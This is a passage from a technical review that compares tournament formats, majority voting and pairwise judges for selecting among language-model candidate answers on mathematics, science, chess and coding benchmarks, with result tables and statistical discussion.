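Before each call, the method checks that the budget covers the prompt and the longest reply allowed. In the judging stage, it compares one solution for each of the most frequent answers and concentrates on answers that could still win.

Chang and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of reasoning questions, with 4,000 tokens per question. BOSS averaged 60.5% correct, compared with 58.9% for a league with a fixed schedule and 59.3% for a fixed split between generating and judging that they tuned beforehand. Without the rule for switching to judging when new answers become rare, BOSS scored 59.0%. Deciding during the run therefore added a little over one point.

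Choosing which pairs to judge mattered less. With the same candidates, returning the most common answer scored 58.4%, simple repeated judging scored 60.3%, and BOSS's full selection method scored 60.5%.

The repeated votes may have added nothing. Each comparison had up to three votes in random order, but the judge ran with its sampling randomness turned off. If such a judge always gives the same verdict for the same order, the majority verdict is simply the one for whichever order came up more often. That is exactly as accurate as one call in a random order, and the tokens used for the extra votes could have gone to another comparison or part of another candidate.

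## Experiments that change the format and keep the rest fixed

A controlled test of tournament formats gives each one the same candidates and the same judge. Few published comparisons do this. ArenaRL, for instance, seeded only one of its formats and measured how well agents performed after training. The experiments below come closer, but their results differ. In one, comparing every pair gains almost six percentage points over a bracket, and in others it gains almost nothing.

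### A bracket against a full round robin

Guan and Du tested several formats on the 300 legal-move chess problems in what they call preliminary experiments. They used eight candidates from GPT-5.2 and the usual vote on five criteria.

| Method | Matches | Correct (%) | Problems solved | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | – | 57.33 | 172 | 0% |
| Single elimination | 7 | 70.00 | 210 | 56% |
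| Swiss, three rounds | 12 | 70.33 | 211 | 57% |
| Double elimination | 14–15 | 72.33 | 217 | 66% |
| Round robin, Copeland score | 28 | 75.67 | 227 | 81% |
| Perfect selection (pass@8) | – | 80.00 | 240 | 100% |

The possible gain is the 22.67 points between one sample and perfect selection. Single elimination achieved 12.67 of them and the round robin 18.33.

Guan and Du conclude that single elimination "captures most of the signal available in the full pairwise preference matrix". That is fair if the round robin is the standard, since the bracket achieved 69% of the round robin's gain with a quarter of the matches. But the bracket passed over a correct candidate on 30 problems, compared with 13 for the round robin, so the extra matches removed more than half of these selection failures.

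A difference of 17 problems is unlikely to be luck. If the two formats never fail on the same problem, the round robin is right on 30 problems where the bracket is wrong, and wrong on 13 where the bracket is right. Two equally good methods would split 43 disagreements at least that unevenly about 1.4% of the time. If some failures coincide, the split is even more lopsided. The draw doesn't explain the difference either, because the best of the five random brackets that Guan and Du tried reached 71.33%.

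*Reward Reasoning Model* found a much smaller difference in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight candidates for each problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, and two judges of different sizes compared them. The round robin picked its winner by Elo rating, and the call counts below assume that it compared every pair.

| Judge | Votes per match | Knockout: calls | Knockout: correct (%) | Round robin: calls | Round robin: correct (%) |
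|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 1 | 7 | 88.2 | 28 | 88.5 |
| RRM-7B | 8 | 56 | 88.7 | 224 | 88.8 |
| RRM-32B | 1 | 7 | 90.0 | 28 | 90.3 |
| RRM-32B | 8 | 56 | 90.4 | 224 | 90.5 |

The round robin is ahead in every row, but never by more than three problems in a thousand. The four rows share the same candidates, so they are not independent confirmations. With the smaller judge, going from 7 calls to 224 gained 0.6 points, while switching to the larger judge and keeping the 7 calls gained 1.8.

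Chen and colleagues ran a knockout on the same GPQA candidates as the full league described earlier, using either of two models or a mixture of both. Neither format was consistently more accurate, and the differences were minor. With 16 candidates and four calls per match, the league takes 480 judge calls and the knockout 60.

The choice of format changed the result on many individual questions but made little difference to overall accuracy. In one comparison, on a set of more than a thousand questions, the league was right and the knockout wrong on 66. Because the totals were close, the knockout was probably right and the league wrong on a similar number.

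Chen and colleagues ran each method once per model and set of questions and give no error bars. For most pool sizes they averaged several smaller tournaments, but the league's results for its largest pools come from a single run. If 66 questions favored each method, chance would typically move the net difference by about 11 questions, or roughly one percentage point, so a real advantage of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

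### Formats between the two

Double elimination solved seven more chess problems than single elimination. Whether chance could easily explain the difference depends on how much the two formats' failures overlap. If double elimination solved seven of the problems that single elimination failed and added no failures of its own, chance would produce a split that uneven, in either direction, about 1.6% of the time. If the two formats failed on entirely different problems, the split would be 30 to 23, which chance could easily produce.

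The Swiss tournament solved one more problem than single elimination, as expected from a format whose winner comes from a hidden knockout.

The same test with candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro can't show which format is better, because Gemini made too few mistakes. A single sample solved 288 of the 300 problems. Single elimination solved 296, double elimination 297 and Swiss 294, while a majority vote, which needs no judge, also solved 297.

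Guan and Du also compared the formats on the chess task that an engine scores in pawns.

| Method | Candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Candidates from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.018 | 1.378 |
| Single elimination | 0.166 | 1.982 |
| Swiss | 0.173 | 1.940 |
| Double elimination | 0.194 | 1.905 |
| Single elimination, five random draws | 0.133 to 0.206 | 1.982 to 2.104 |

The formats rank in opposite orders for the two models. For Gemini, all three formats score within the range that single elimination produces when only the draw changes. For GPT-5.2, the main single-elimination run scored the lowest of the five draws, and both formats that use more comparisons scored even lower.

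A single move can change these averages a lot because a position with a forced mate counts as plus or minus 100 pawns. Choosing one more or one fewer mating move shifts the average over 300 problems by about a third of a pawn, while the largest difference between two formats in the main runs is 0.077. In the test, tournaments chose better moves than one sample did, but the differences between formats are too small to rank them reliably.

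*WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) tested formats on a different kind of candidate, reward programs, which are pieces of code that score an agent's behaviour while it learns. The system writes ten programs, trains agents with each, and uses a vision-language model to compare images of the agents in action. The comparison of formats used one environment, a grid world in which the agent must find a key, unlock a chamber and get past a guardian. The experiment froze the candidates at two points, after 1 million and 10 million training steps.

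One of the formats was a sequential scan. With ten candidates at each of the two points, the formats cost:

| Format | Matches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan, winner stays | 18 | $2.97 |
| Swiss, five rounds | 50 | $8.48 |
| Round robin | 90 | $15.40 |

Each match cost about 17 cents in every format, so the total cost depends almost entirely on the number of matches. After 1 million steps, Swiss and round robin picked the same program and the scan picked another. After 10 million steps, Swiss and round robin agreed on the top three. The Swiss format's five rounds are more than a hidden knockout needs for ten candidates, which gives it a chance to correct early errors.

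The experiment used two pools from one environment and mainly measured agreement with the round robin. In a separate check on the pool from 10 million steps, the judge preferred the program with the higher success rate in 169 of 180 comparisons (93.9%).

Triantafyllidis and colleagues didn't test a balanced bracket, so the scan's weak results aren't evidence against brackets in general. If the best of ten candidates wins each match with probability 0.939, it survives a randomly ordered scan 72% of the time and a balanced bracket 81% of the time.

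They also let each format guide a longer run, where the rankings influenced which programs the system revised or dropped. With the Swiss format, the system declared success after two assessments and 10 million steps. With the scan, it took six assessments and 50 million steps, cost more in total and produced a weaker agent. A format that costs less per assessment can therefore cost more overall if its mistakes prolong the work, although this too is a single case. The Swiss run also ended with a better agent than the round-robin run, but Triantafyllidis and colleagues warn against crediting this to better rankings, since the two formats had produced the same top three.

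### Ranking solutions or ranking distinct answers

Yao and colleagues report that the bracket comes out ahead by ten points or more. This test used the public collection and the judge from their experiment with the weakest models, but included all the models, between 15 and 58 per competition. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over samples of 10%, 20% and 50% of the solutions.

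| Competition | One solution | Majority vote | Knockout | Copeland | Bradley–Terry | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 69.9 | 93.9 | 95.6 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 78.8 |
| BRUMO 2025 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 93.4 | 93.2 | 87.7 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 58.3 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 79.7 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 87.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 | 77.5 | 76.7 | 77.9 |

The knockout averaged 95.1% over the four competitions, compared with 86.2% for Bradley–Terry, 85.0% for Copeland and 80.7% for Elo. On the November HMMT problems, Bradley–Terry, Copeland and Elo all did worse than picking a solution at random.

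The knockout's advantage probably came mainly from its use of popularity rather than from its format. Copeland, Bradley–Terry and Elo again ranked distinct final answers, here the four most common, and ignored how many solutions supported each. The knockout starts from individual solutions, so an answer that twenty solutions share has twenty chances to survive. Popularity was a strong clue because most solutions were correct. The knockout's average was also within half a point of that of majority voting, which uses popularity alone.

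The results for different sample sizes fit this explanation. On the November HMMT problems, Copeland's accuracy fell from 84.1% with the smallest sample (6 solutions) to 68.3% with the largest (30), while the knockout's rose from 90.0% to 94.0%. When 88% of solutions are correct, six solutions often all give the same correct answer, so every ranking rule selects it. A sample of 30 is more likely to include several wrong answers.

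The comparison is also weaker because Yao and colleagues state that Copeland, Bradley–Terry and Elo shared one set of judgments, but not whether the knockout used it too. The knockout's results in their test with the weakest models suggest that it may have used different judgments.

| Number of models | One solution | Knockout | Copeland | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.2 | 9.3 | 26.7 | 27.0 |
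| 10 | 26.9 | 40.9 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 40.9 | 69.4 | 70.8 | 70.7 |
| 30 | 52.1 | 83.6 | 63.7 | 60.7 |

The order reverses because a knockout favors answers that many solutions share. When only one solution in nine is correct, the right answer has few entries in the knockout, but a ranking of distinct answers treats it the same as any other answer.

It doesn't explain why the knockout with three models did worse than a random choice. That can happen only if correct solutions lose more than half of their matches against incorrect ones on some problems. Yet Bradley–Terry and both main versions of the method that Yao and colleagues propose all scored exactly 27.0% with three models and 36.3% with five. These ties suggest that all three methods found the correct answer almost every time it was in the pool. With a judge that accurate, a knockout should not do worse than a random choice. The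 knockout may have used other comparisons or a different procedure, so its low scores are weak evidence against the format.

Which answers enter the tournament can therefore matter more than its format. Entering every solution keeps useful information when most samples are likely to be correct. When correct answers are rare, entering each distinct answer once prevents repeated wrong answers from outnumbering them.

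### When the format can make a difference

Leaving aside the popularity effect, the gain from comparing every pair ranges from 5.7 points on the chess problems to about zero on GPQA. The number of correct candidates explains part of this range. In the earlier calculation, with one correct candidate among eight and a match accuracy of 0.8, a round robin succeeds about 65% of the time and a bracket 51%. If four of the eight are correct, a random bracket succeeds 92% of the time, so no other format can gain more than eight points.

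On the chess problems with at least one correct candidate, a single sample was right 72% of the time, so nearly six of the eight candidates were correct on average. The round robin's gain must therefore come mostly from a minority of problems with few correct candidates.

Another format can improve on single elimination only by avoiding its selection failures, so the rate of those failures limits the possible gain. With sixteen candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Guan and Du found no selection failures on AIME or the legal-move chess problems, but found rates of 6.5% on HMMT and 13.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5.2 also had its highest rate on Humanity's Last Exam. The format comparison covered only chess, so it left out Humanity's Last Exam, where a better format could have helped most.

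The format can affect the result only when the judge's accuracy is between chance and perfect. If the judge is always right, every format returns a correct candidate, and if it guesses, every format amounts to a random choice. Guan and Du argue that a match accuracy of 87.9% makes the format unimportant, because a correct solution is unlikely to be eliminated. This holds when there are several correct solutions, but a lone correct solution still fails to win the tournament about a third of the time, as calculated earlier.

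Persistent errors also favour the round robin, provided that they vary from pair to pair. Both the chess and the GPQA experiments show signs of such persistence. On the chess problems, asking a generic question five times instead of once gained only 2.3 points, whereas playing all 28 matches gained 5.7 over the bracket. Chen and colleagues found that the knockout's accuracy hardly changed beyond two calls per match for a single model, or four for the mixture. They attribute this to the low sampling randomness of their judges, for which two calls already cover both orders of presentation.

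By that reasoning the league should have beaten the knockout on GPQA, and it didn't. One possible reason is that the judge preferred some wrong answers to nearly every opponent, so they won the league as easily as the knockout. Another is the scoring rule, since the league averaged win rates while the chess experiment counted matches won. Chen and colleagues describe both problems in theory, but their published totals don't show which occurred.

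None of these studies gives a bracket and a round robin the same number of judge calls. For the chess problems, matching them would take 40 calls per bracket match instead of 10. *Reward Reasoning Model* allows a rough comparison. A knockout with eight votes per match took 56 calls and scored 88.7% and 90.4% with the two judges. A round robin with one vote per match took 28 calls and scored 88.5% and 90.3%. The knockout scored slightly higher but used twice as many calls, so neither format has a clear advantage there.

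### How many problems a test needs

Most of these experiments are too small to detect a modest effect. Suppose that on 10% of problems one format returns a correct answer and the other doesn't, and the better format is right on 60% of those. Its overall advantage is then two percentage points. A test would need about 1,900 problems for an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The chess set has 300 problems, and each competition in the test by Yao and colleagues has 30. They repeated the test ten times with new samples of solutions, which reduces the noise from sampling but doesn't add new problems.

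Researchers can learn more from the same problems by storing the judge's verdict on every pair of candidates. With eight candidates, they can then replay all 315 possible brackets and calculate the exact average result for single elimination. They can do the same for Swiss and double elimination. The replays need no further judge calls, and the only remaining sources of chance are the problems and the candidates. But because the replays treat each stored verdict as fixed, researchers can't use them to measure how well a format corrects errors that would change if the judge read the pair again. Measuring that requires at least two separate sets of verdicts on the same pairs.

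## Selecting among solutions to mathematical and scientific problems

Solutions to a mathematics problem usually end in a number, and solutions to a multiple-choice question end in a letter. Candidates with the same final answer are all correct or all incorrect, so a program can group them without a judge and select the most common answer. This method is called majority voting, or self-consistency. Even Singh and colleagues, who developed the pairwise method V1-Infer, write that voting suffices in fields like mathematics. A tournament in these fields has to outperform majority voting, which requires no judge calls.

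### When voting beats a bracket

Voting works well if the wrong answers differ from one another, but badly if the model keeps making the same mistake. The table gives the probability of returning a correct answer from eight candidates. The vote breaks ties at random, and the bracket has a match accuracy of 0.8.

| Chance that a candidate is correct | Vote, wrong answers all different | Vote, wrong answers all the same | Bracket |
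|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.003 | 0.339 |
| 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.126 | 0.720 |
| 0.5 | 0.969 | 0.500 | 0.887 |

If no two wrong answers match, two correct candidates are enough to win a vote that picks the most common answer, but a knockout tournament can eliminate both. If all the wrong answers match, the vote usually fails unless the model is right more than half the time. On real problems, some wrong answers match and others don't.

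### Skipping matches between identical answers

A match between two candidates with the same final answer doesn't help determine which answer is correct. Such matches are common. If five of eight candidates share an answer and the other three all differ, 10 of the 28 possible pairs have the same answer. On a question with four options, at least 480 of the 2,016 pairs among 64 candidates have the same answer, with the minimum reached when the candidates are split evenly among the options.

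A system can use fewer judge calls by pairing only candidates with different answers and stopping when one answer remains. If all the candidates agree, it needs no calls. However, matches between identical answers help eliminate copies of a popular wrong answer. Suppose one of eight candidates is correct and the other seven share a wrong answer. In an ordinary knockout bracket, the correct candidate needs only three wins, because the wrong ones eliminate one another. If identical answers never meet, the correct candidate has to beat all seven.

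More generally, suppose c candidates are correct and w are copies of one wrong answer. Each match removes a wrong candidate if the judge is right and a correct one if the judge is wrong. The correct answer wins if the judge gets w matches right before it gets c wrong, which has the same probability as getting at least w of c + w − 1 matches right. The next table compares this with other methods, again for eight candidates and a match accuracy of 0.8.

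| Correct candidates | Majority vote | One candidate per answer | Ordinary bracket | Bracket without identical-answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.512 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.741 | 0.577 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.857 | 0.852 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.967 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.957 | 0.995 |

Skipping uninformative matches makes a bracket behave more like a vote, which helps when at least half the candidates are correct and hurts when correct candidates are rare. This assumes the judge's errors are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake about every copy of an answer, extra copies of the correct answer help little.

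### PairJudge RM

In *PairJudge RM*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) used this kind of bracket with a judge they trained for the purpose. The judge reads two solutions with different answers, reasons in writing, and labels each one correct or incorrect. If only one is labelled correct, it advances. If both are, a coin flip decides, although two different answers can't both be right. If neither is, both drop out. Solutions left without an opponent that has a different answer wait for the next round, which favours the most common answer. The published pseudocode doesn't cover the case where every solution drops out.

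In one example, the problem is to find the perimeter of a regular hexagon made of six equilateral triangles, each with a perimeter of 21 inches. One solution finds a side length of 7 inches and gives an answer of 42 inches. Another multiplies 21 by 6 and gives 126. The judge eliminates the second solution for treating perimeter as if it were area.

Liu and colleagues built the training data in January 2025 or earlier, as follows:

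1. They took about 859,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection, and kept about 426,000. They dropped multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, and proofs, which are hard to check automatically.
2. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 24 solutions to each problem.
3. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged 343,000 knockout tournaments, using only problems with both correct and incorrect solutions. This produced 2.2 million comparisons.
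4. Liu and colleagues kept the 1.3 million comparisons in which both labels were right, then removed those that didn't follow the required format. That left 432,000.
5. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these comparisons.

Training the judge on pairs collected from tournaments exposed it to the kinds of matches it would later decide, including those between answers that had advanced from earlier rounds.

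The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition problems, with 64 candidate answers per problem. The scoring-model column shows whichever of eight reward models did best in each row, an advantage that a model chosen in advance would not have.

| Problems | Model that wrote the candidates | One attempt | Best scoring model | Majority vote | PairJudge RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
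| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B | 42.0 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 65.6 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.6 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 80.4 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-70B | 59.2 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 77.4 |
| Olympiad Bench | Llama-3.1-8B | 12.3 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 25.5 |
| Olympiad Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 41.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Olympiad Bench | Llama-3.1-70B | 25.9 | 32.4 | 36.7 | 37.8 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the tournament's lead over the best scoring model, which averages 6.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.9 on Olympiad Bench across pools of 16, 32 and 64 candidates. Its lead over voting, the stronger rival, averages only 3.6 points on MATH-500 and 1.1 on Olympiad Bench. Voting beat the tournament in two of the eighteen comparisons, both on Olympiad Bench. In one of them, with 16 candidates from Llama-3.1-70B, voting scored 35.6% and the tournament 33.9%.

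The largest gain in the table is also less useful than it looks, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that was trained as the judge, solves 73.6% of MATH-500 in one attempt. That is more than the tournament achieved with 64 solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, so anyone with access to Qwen could have asked it for the answer instead of training it to choose among weaker ones. The fairest test is on Qwen's own solutions, where the tournament beat voting by 2.4 points on MATH-500, or 12 problems, using up to 63 judge calls per problem.

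In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues trained one judge to compare solutions and another to check them one at a time, with the same computing budget. With 64 candidates from Qwen for each MATH-500 problem, selecting with the comparing judge gave the correct answer on 79.2% of problems. Discarding the solutions that the checking judge rejected and voting on the rest gave 78.6%, or three fewer problems. Picking the solution with the checking judge's highest confidence score gave 76.4%.

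All these models date from 2024, and newer ones score far higher on competition mathematics, so the scores are out of date. The comparison with voting is still relevant because later experiments show the same pattern.

### JETTS: ten judges against the vote

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced JETTS, a benchmark that measures how much a judge improves a model's answers. Each pool has ten candidates, one from greedy decoding and nine from random sampling. The judge compares all 45 pairs in both orders, which takes 90 calls. A candidate gets a point if it wins in both orders, and both candidates get half a point if the verdicts conflict.

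The benchmark's main measure is

h = (judge's result − greedy result) / (perfect selection − greedy result).

A judge scores 0 if it does only as well as always returning the greedy answer, and 1 if its selection is perfect. Across mathematics, programming and general instructions, the best of ten judges scored 0.177 and the best reward model 0.113. Random selection scored −0.193, because the greedy answer is usually better than a random sample.

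No judge reliably beat majority voting in mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, only two judges clearly beat it, both with 70 billion parameters, and only when weaker models wrote the candidates. One of the two also beat it on the hardest problems from MATH, with small and medium-sized generators. As with PairJudge RM, these judges may have been able to solve many of the problems themselves. When the judge was about a tenth the size of the generator, its choices in mathematics were on average worse than the generator's greedy answer.

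Zhou and colleagues also found that judges with similar scores on RewardBench, a standard judge benchmark, can differ in how well they select answers. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic are only about 4 points apart on RewardBench, but on JETTS the smaller one scored 0.039 and the larger one 0.177. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often pick the right one by its style. In best-of-n selection, all the candidates usually come from one model and have a similar style.

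### Graduate-level science questions

The knockout by Chen and colleagues did better against voting. On GPQA, the accuracy of a mixture of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B rose from 45% with one candidate to 55% with 64. On the "diamond" subset of GPQA, the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B rose from 60% to 72% with 16 candidates. With equal numbers of candidates, the knockout consistently beat voting for every model or mixture except Llama 3.1 on its own.

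That comparison favours the knockout because it makes judge calls as well as generating candidates, but the knockout also beat voting with fewer calls in total. For the mixture, a knockout among eight candidates with four judge calls per match takes 8 + 4 × 7 = 36 calls, and it beat a vote among 64 candidates. For QwQ-32B, a knockout among four candidates with two judge calls per match takes 10 calls, and it beat a vote among 16. These counts ignore the length of the calls, and the judge has to read two solutions in each of its calls. Still, the accuracy of voting had nearly levelled off, so more candidates would probably not have closed the gap. These results also lack error bars.

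The gains were concentrated on questions where the judge was usually right. Chen and colleagues used their first run to find questions that had both correct and incorrect candidates and on which the judge had picked the correct one more than half the time. In new runs on those questions, the mixture's accuracy rose from 55% to 80% as they added candidates. When they kept only questions on which the judge had been more accurate, the result came closer to 100%. A deployed system couldn't select questions this way, because it would need the answer key.

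The knockout's benefit also varies by subject. Chen and colleagues tested it on MMLU-Pro, with 100 questions from each of 14 subjects. In engineering, accuracy rose clearly with the number of candidates for both models and for the mixture. In philosophy, Llama 3.1 improved more than the other model or the mixture. They attribute the variation to comparison helping more with reasoning than with factual knowledge. With 100 questions per subject, each score has a standard error of up to five points, so the differences between subjects are only suggestive. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict also helped, especially with larger pools of candidates.

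### Stronger models and judges in 2026

Guan and Du measured the percentage of correct answers from their single-elimination method and three alternatives, each choosing among eight candidates. The alternatives were majority voting; Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that scores each solution; and approval voting, in which the same five judges approve or reject each solution separately and the one with the most approvals wins.

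| Task set | Model that wrote the candidates | Majority vote | Reward model | Approval votes | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 78.0 | 82.7 |
| AIME | Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 24.0 | 28.7 | 31.3 |
| HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 54.8 |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 26.9 | 30.1 | 36.6 | 39.8 |
| HMMT | Qwen3-8B | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10.8 |
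| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Qwen3-8B | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 14.3 |

The tournament is ahead in every row, but some leads are small. The next table gives its lead in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Guan and Du didn't calculate intervals for Qwen3-8B.

| Task set | Model that wrote the candidates | Lead over majority vote | Lead over approval votes |
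|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3 (−0.7 to 3.3) | 1.3 (−0.7 to 4.0) |
| AIME | GPT-5.2 | 16.7 (10.7 to 22.7) | 4.7 (1.3 to 10.7) |
| HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.3 (1.1 to 8.6) | 4.3 (0.0 to 9.7) |
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 12.9 (4.3 to 21.5) | 3.2 (−1.1 to 8.6) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 (0.3 to 4.3) | 3.3 (0.7 to 6.0) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 3.0 (1.0 to 5.3) | 2.3 (0.7 to 4.7) |

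Five of the six intervals for the lead over voting exclude zero, as do three of the six for the lead over approval. The intervals come from resampling the problems, so they don't account for randomness in the draw or in the judges' verdicts.

The lead over voting was largest for GPT-5.2 on AIME. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same answer. If one candidate is correct and the other seven all give different answers, the vote is an eight-way tie and picks the correct answer 12.5% of the time. Guan and Du measured a match accuracy of 85.6% on these candidates, and at that accuracy a bracket would pick the correct answer about 63% of the time. Pools like this may explain part of the lead, but Guan and Du don't report how the answers were distributed.

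The result also depends on the judge's instructions. Guan and Du tried replacing the five criteria with five repeats of the generic question. With Gemini's candidates, the tournament then chose correct answers less often than voting did on all four task sets.

| Task set | Majority vote | Tournament, generic question | Tournament, five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 96.7 | 95.3 | 98.0 |
| HMMT | 50.5 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
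| Humanity's Last Exam | 48.0 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| Chess, legal last move | 99.0 | 96.7 | 98.7 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the generic tournament made 70 comparisons per question, counting both orders of each pair, and answered 14 fewer questions correctly than voting, which made no comparisons. With GPT-5.2's candidates, the tournament beat voting on the other three question sets but lost again on Humanity's Last Exam, by three questions.

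A small model can also judge its own solutions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own using the five criteria, the tournament beat majority voting by 90.0% to 88.0% on AIME and by 38.7% to 37.6% on HMMT, where the difference was one problem. Approval votes from the same model did worse than majority voting on both. With GPT-5-mini, the tournament had larger leads over majority voting, of 11.3 and 9.7 points.

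### Missing answers and missed answers

This table breaks down the errors for 16 candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The breakdown at the start of the report covered GPT-5.2. All columns except the last show percentages of tasks.

| Task set | Correct answer returned | No correct candidate | Selection failure | Success when a correct candidate was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
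| HMMT | 59.1 | 34.4 | 6.5 | 90 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.0 | 34.3 | 13.7 | 79 |

Gemini found a correct answer to many more HMMT problems than GPT-5.2 did, but the tournament failed to select it on six of them, compared with one for GPT-5.2. Some of these six may be problems that Gemini rarely solves, so that the pool contains only one correct candidate.

On the exam, 34% of Gemini's candidate pools and 72% of GPT-5.2's contained no correct answer, which are surprisingly high shares for a multiple-choice test. If a question had five options and the 16 candidates guessed independently, only about 3% of pools would lack the right answer. The candidates must often have agreed on the same few wrong options. On such questions, more samples from the same model would add little, and no selection method could help.

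### Comparing solutions without a bracket

A judge can also compare more than two solutions at once. Buvanesh and colleagues use random groups of four, with new groups in each round. They tested this method on HMMT 2025 problems and a set of logic puzzles, with 128 candidates for each problem. Its best accuracy was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the better alternative, V1-Infer or separate scoring, and it matched that alternative's best accuracy with 17% to 41% less compute. Scoring in random pairs also gave more consistent rankings than V1-Infer's pairing of similar candidates, so the larger groups explain only part of the difference.

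Another approach keeps the vote and adjusts it. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, use the generator's own confidence, which they calculate from the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote. For any two answers, the method compares every solution that supports one with every solution that supports the other. The comparison score is the share of pairs in which the first answer's solution is more confident, minus the share in which it is less confident. Each answer's advantage A is the average of its scores against the other answers, with more weight on popular ones. Its final score is

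votes × e^A.

Suppose answer X has five votes and answer Y has three, and Y's solution has the higher confidence in 12 of the 15 pairs. Y's advantage is (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6, and X's is −0.6. Y's final score is 3 × e^0.6 ≈ 5.5 and X's is 5 × e^−0.6 ≈ 2.7, so Y wins. Because the advantage is always between −1 and 1, an answer cannot overtake a rival with more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as many votes.

This method is a round robin between answers that needs no judge calls. With 32 solutions per problem from Qwen3-1.7B, it raised accuracy over plain voting from 69.5% to 75.0% on AIME 2024, from 27.0% to 30.0% on HMMT 2025, and from 44.4% to 46.7% on GPQA diamond. Returning the most confident solution gave 62.0% on AIME 2024, so confidence was more useful for correcting the vote than for replacing it. Across 33 combinations of models and benchmarks, the average gain was about two points.

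Hua and colleagues also looked at problems where the vote failed although a correct answer was in the pool. In 70% to 92% of these, depending on the model and the benchmark, comparing confidence favoured the correct answer over a wrong answer with at least as many votes. This range doesn't show how often the same comparison would favour a wrong answer when the vote was right, but the accuracy gains include both effects. Yao and colleagues likewise got their best results from a rule that combined comparisons with credit for popular answers. Hua and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, and their confidence score requires word probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

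## Selecting among programs and code patches

Two correct programs seldom match as text. They may use different names, data structures or algorithms, so counting identical candidates is of little use for code. Instead, a system can run all the candidates on the same inputs, group those with the same outputs, and return a program from the largest group. This is majority voting by behaviour, and it fails when the most common behaviour is wrong.

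Benchmarks check programs with hidden tests. In CodeContests, a set of problems from programming contests, a problem has on average 2 public tests and about 202 hidden ones, so a candidate can pass every test available to the system and still be wrong. The same is true of patches, which are changes to an existing code base meant to fix a reported issue.

### Settling a match by running both programs

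Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, use execution to help the judge decide each match. Their method, also called S\*, works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 programs and revises each one up to twice, using the results of the public tests.
2. A model writes test inputs. The system runs every program on them and groups the programs by their outputs.
3. For each pair of groups, the system picks one program from each. The judge writes new inputs on which the two programs should behave differently, the system runs both, and the judge sees the outputs and picks the better program.
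4. The group that wins the most matches wins the tournament, and the system returns one of its programs at random.

This is a round robin between groups, decided by Copeland score. Six groups play 15 matches, however many programs they contain.

Running the programs makes the judge's task easier. If two programs give different outputs for a valid input that has only one right output, at least one program is wrong. The judge can then examine one small case instead of tracing two programs in full. It also doesn't have to work out the right output in advance, as a model that writes complete tests must.

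Li and colleagues tested this selection step separately on LiveCodeBench v4, with eight programs per problem. Every method first discarded programs that failed the public tests. GPT-4o mini wrote the tests for the second method and the distinguishing inputs for the last. The figures are percentages of problems solved, with one column for each model that wrote the programs.

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
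|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tests only | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
| Model-written tests | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Judge reads pairs | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Judge sees distinguishing outputs | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 |

Execution improved on reading alone for every model, by 1.8 points on average. Li and colleagues conclude that model-written tests don't help, and they report an average of 53.1% for them, below the 53.8% for public tests. But the four results in that row of the table average 55.3%, close to the 55.7% for the judge that only reads, so model-written tests did better than the paper suggests. Each experiment was run only once.

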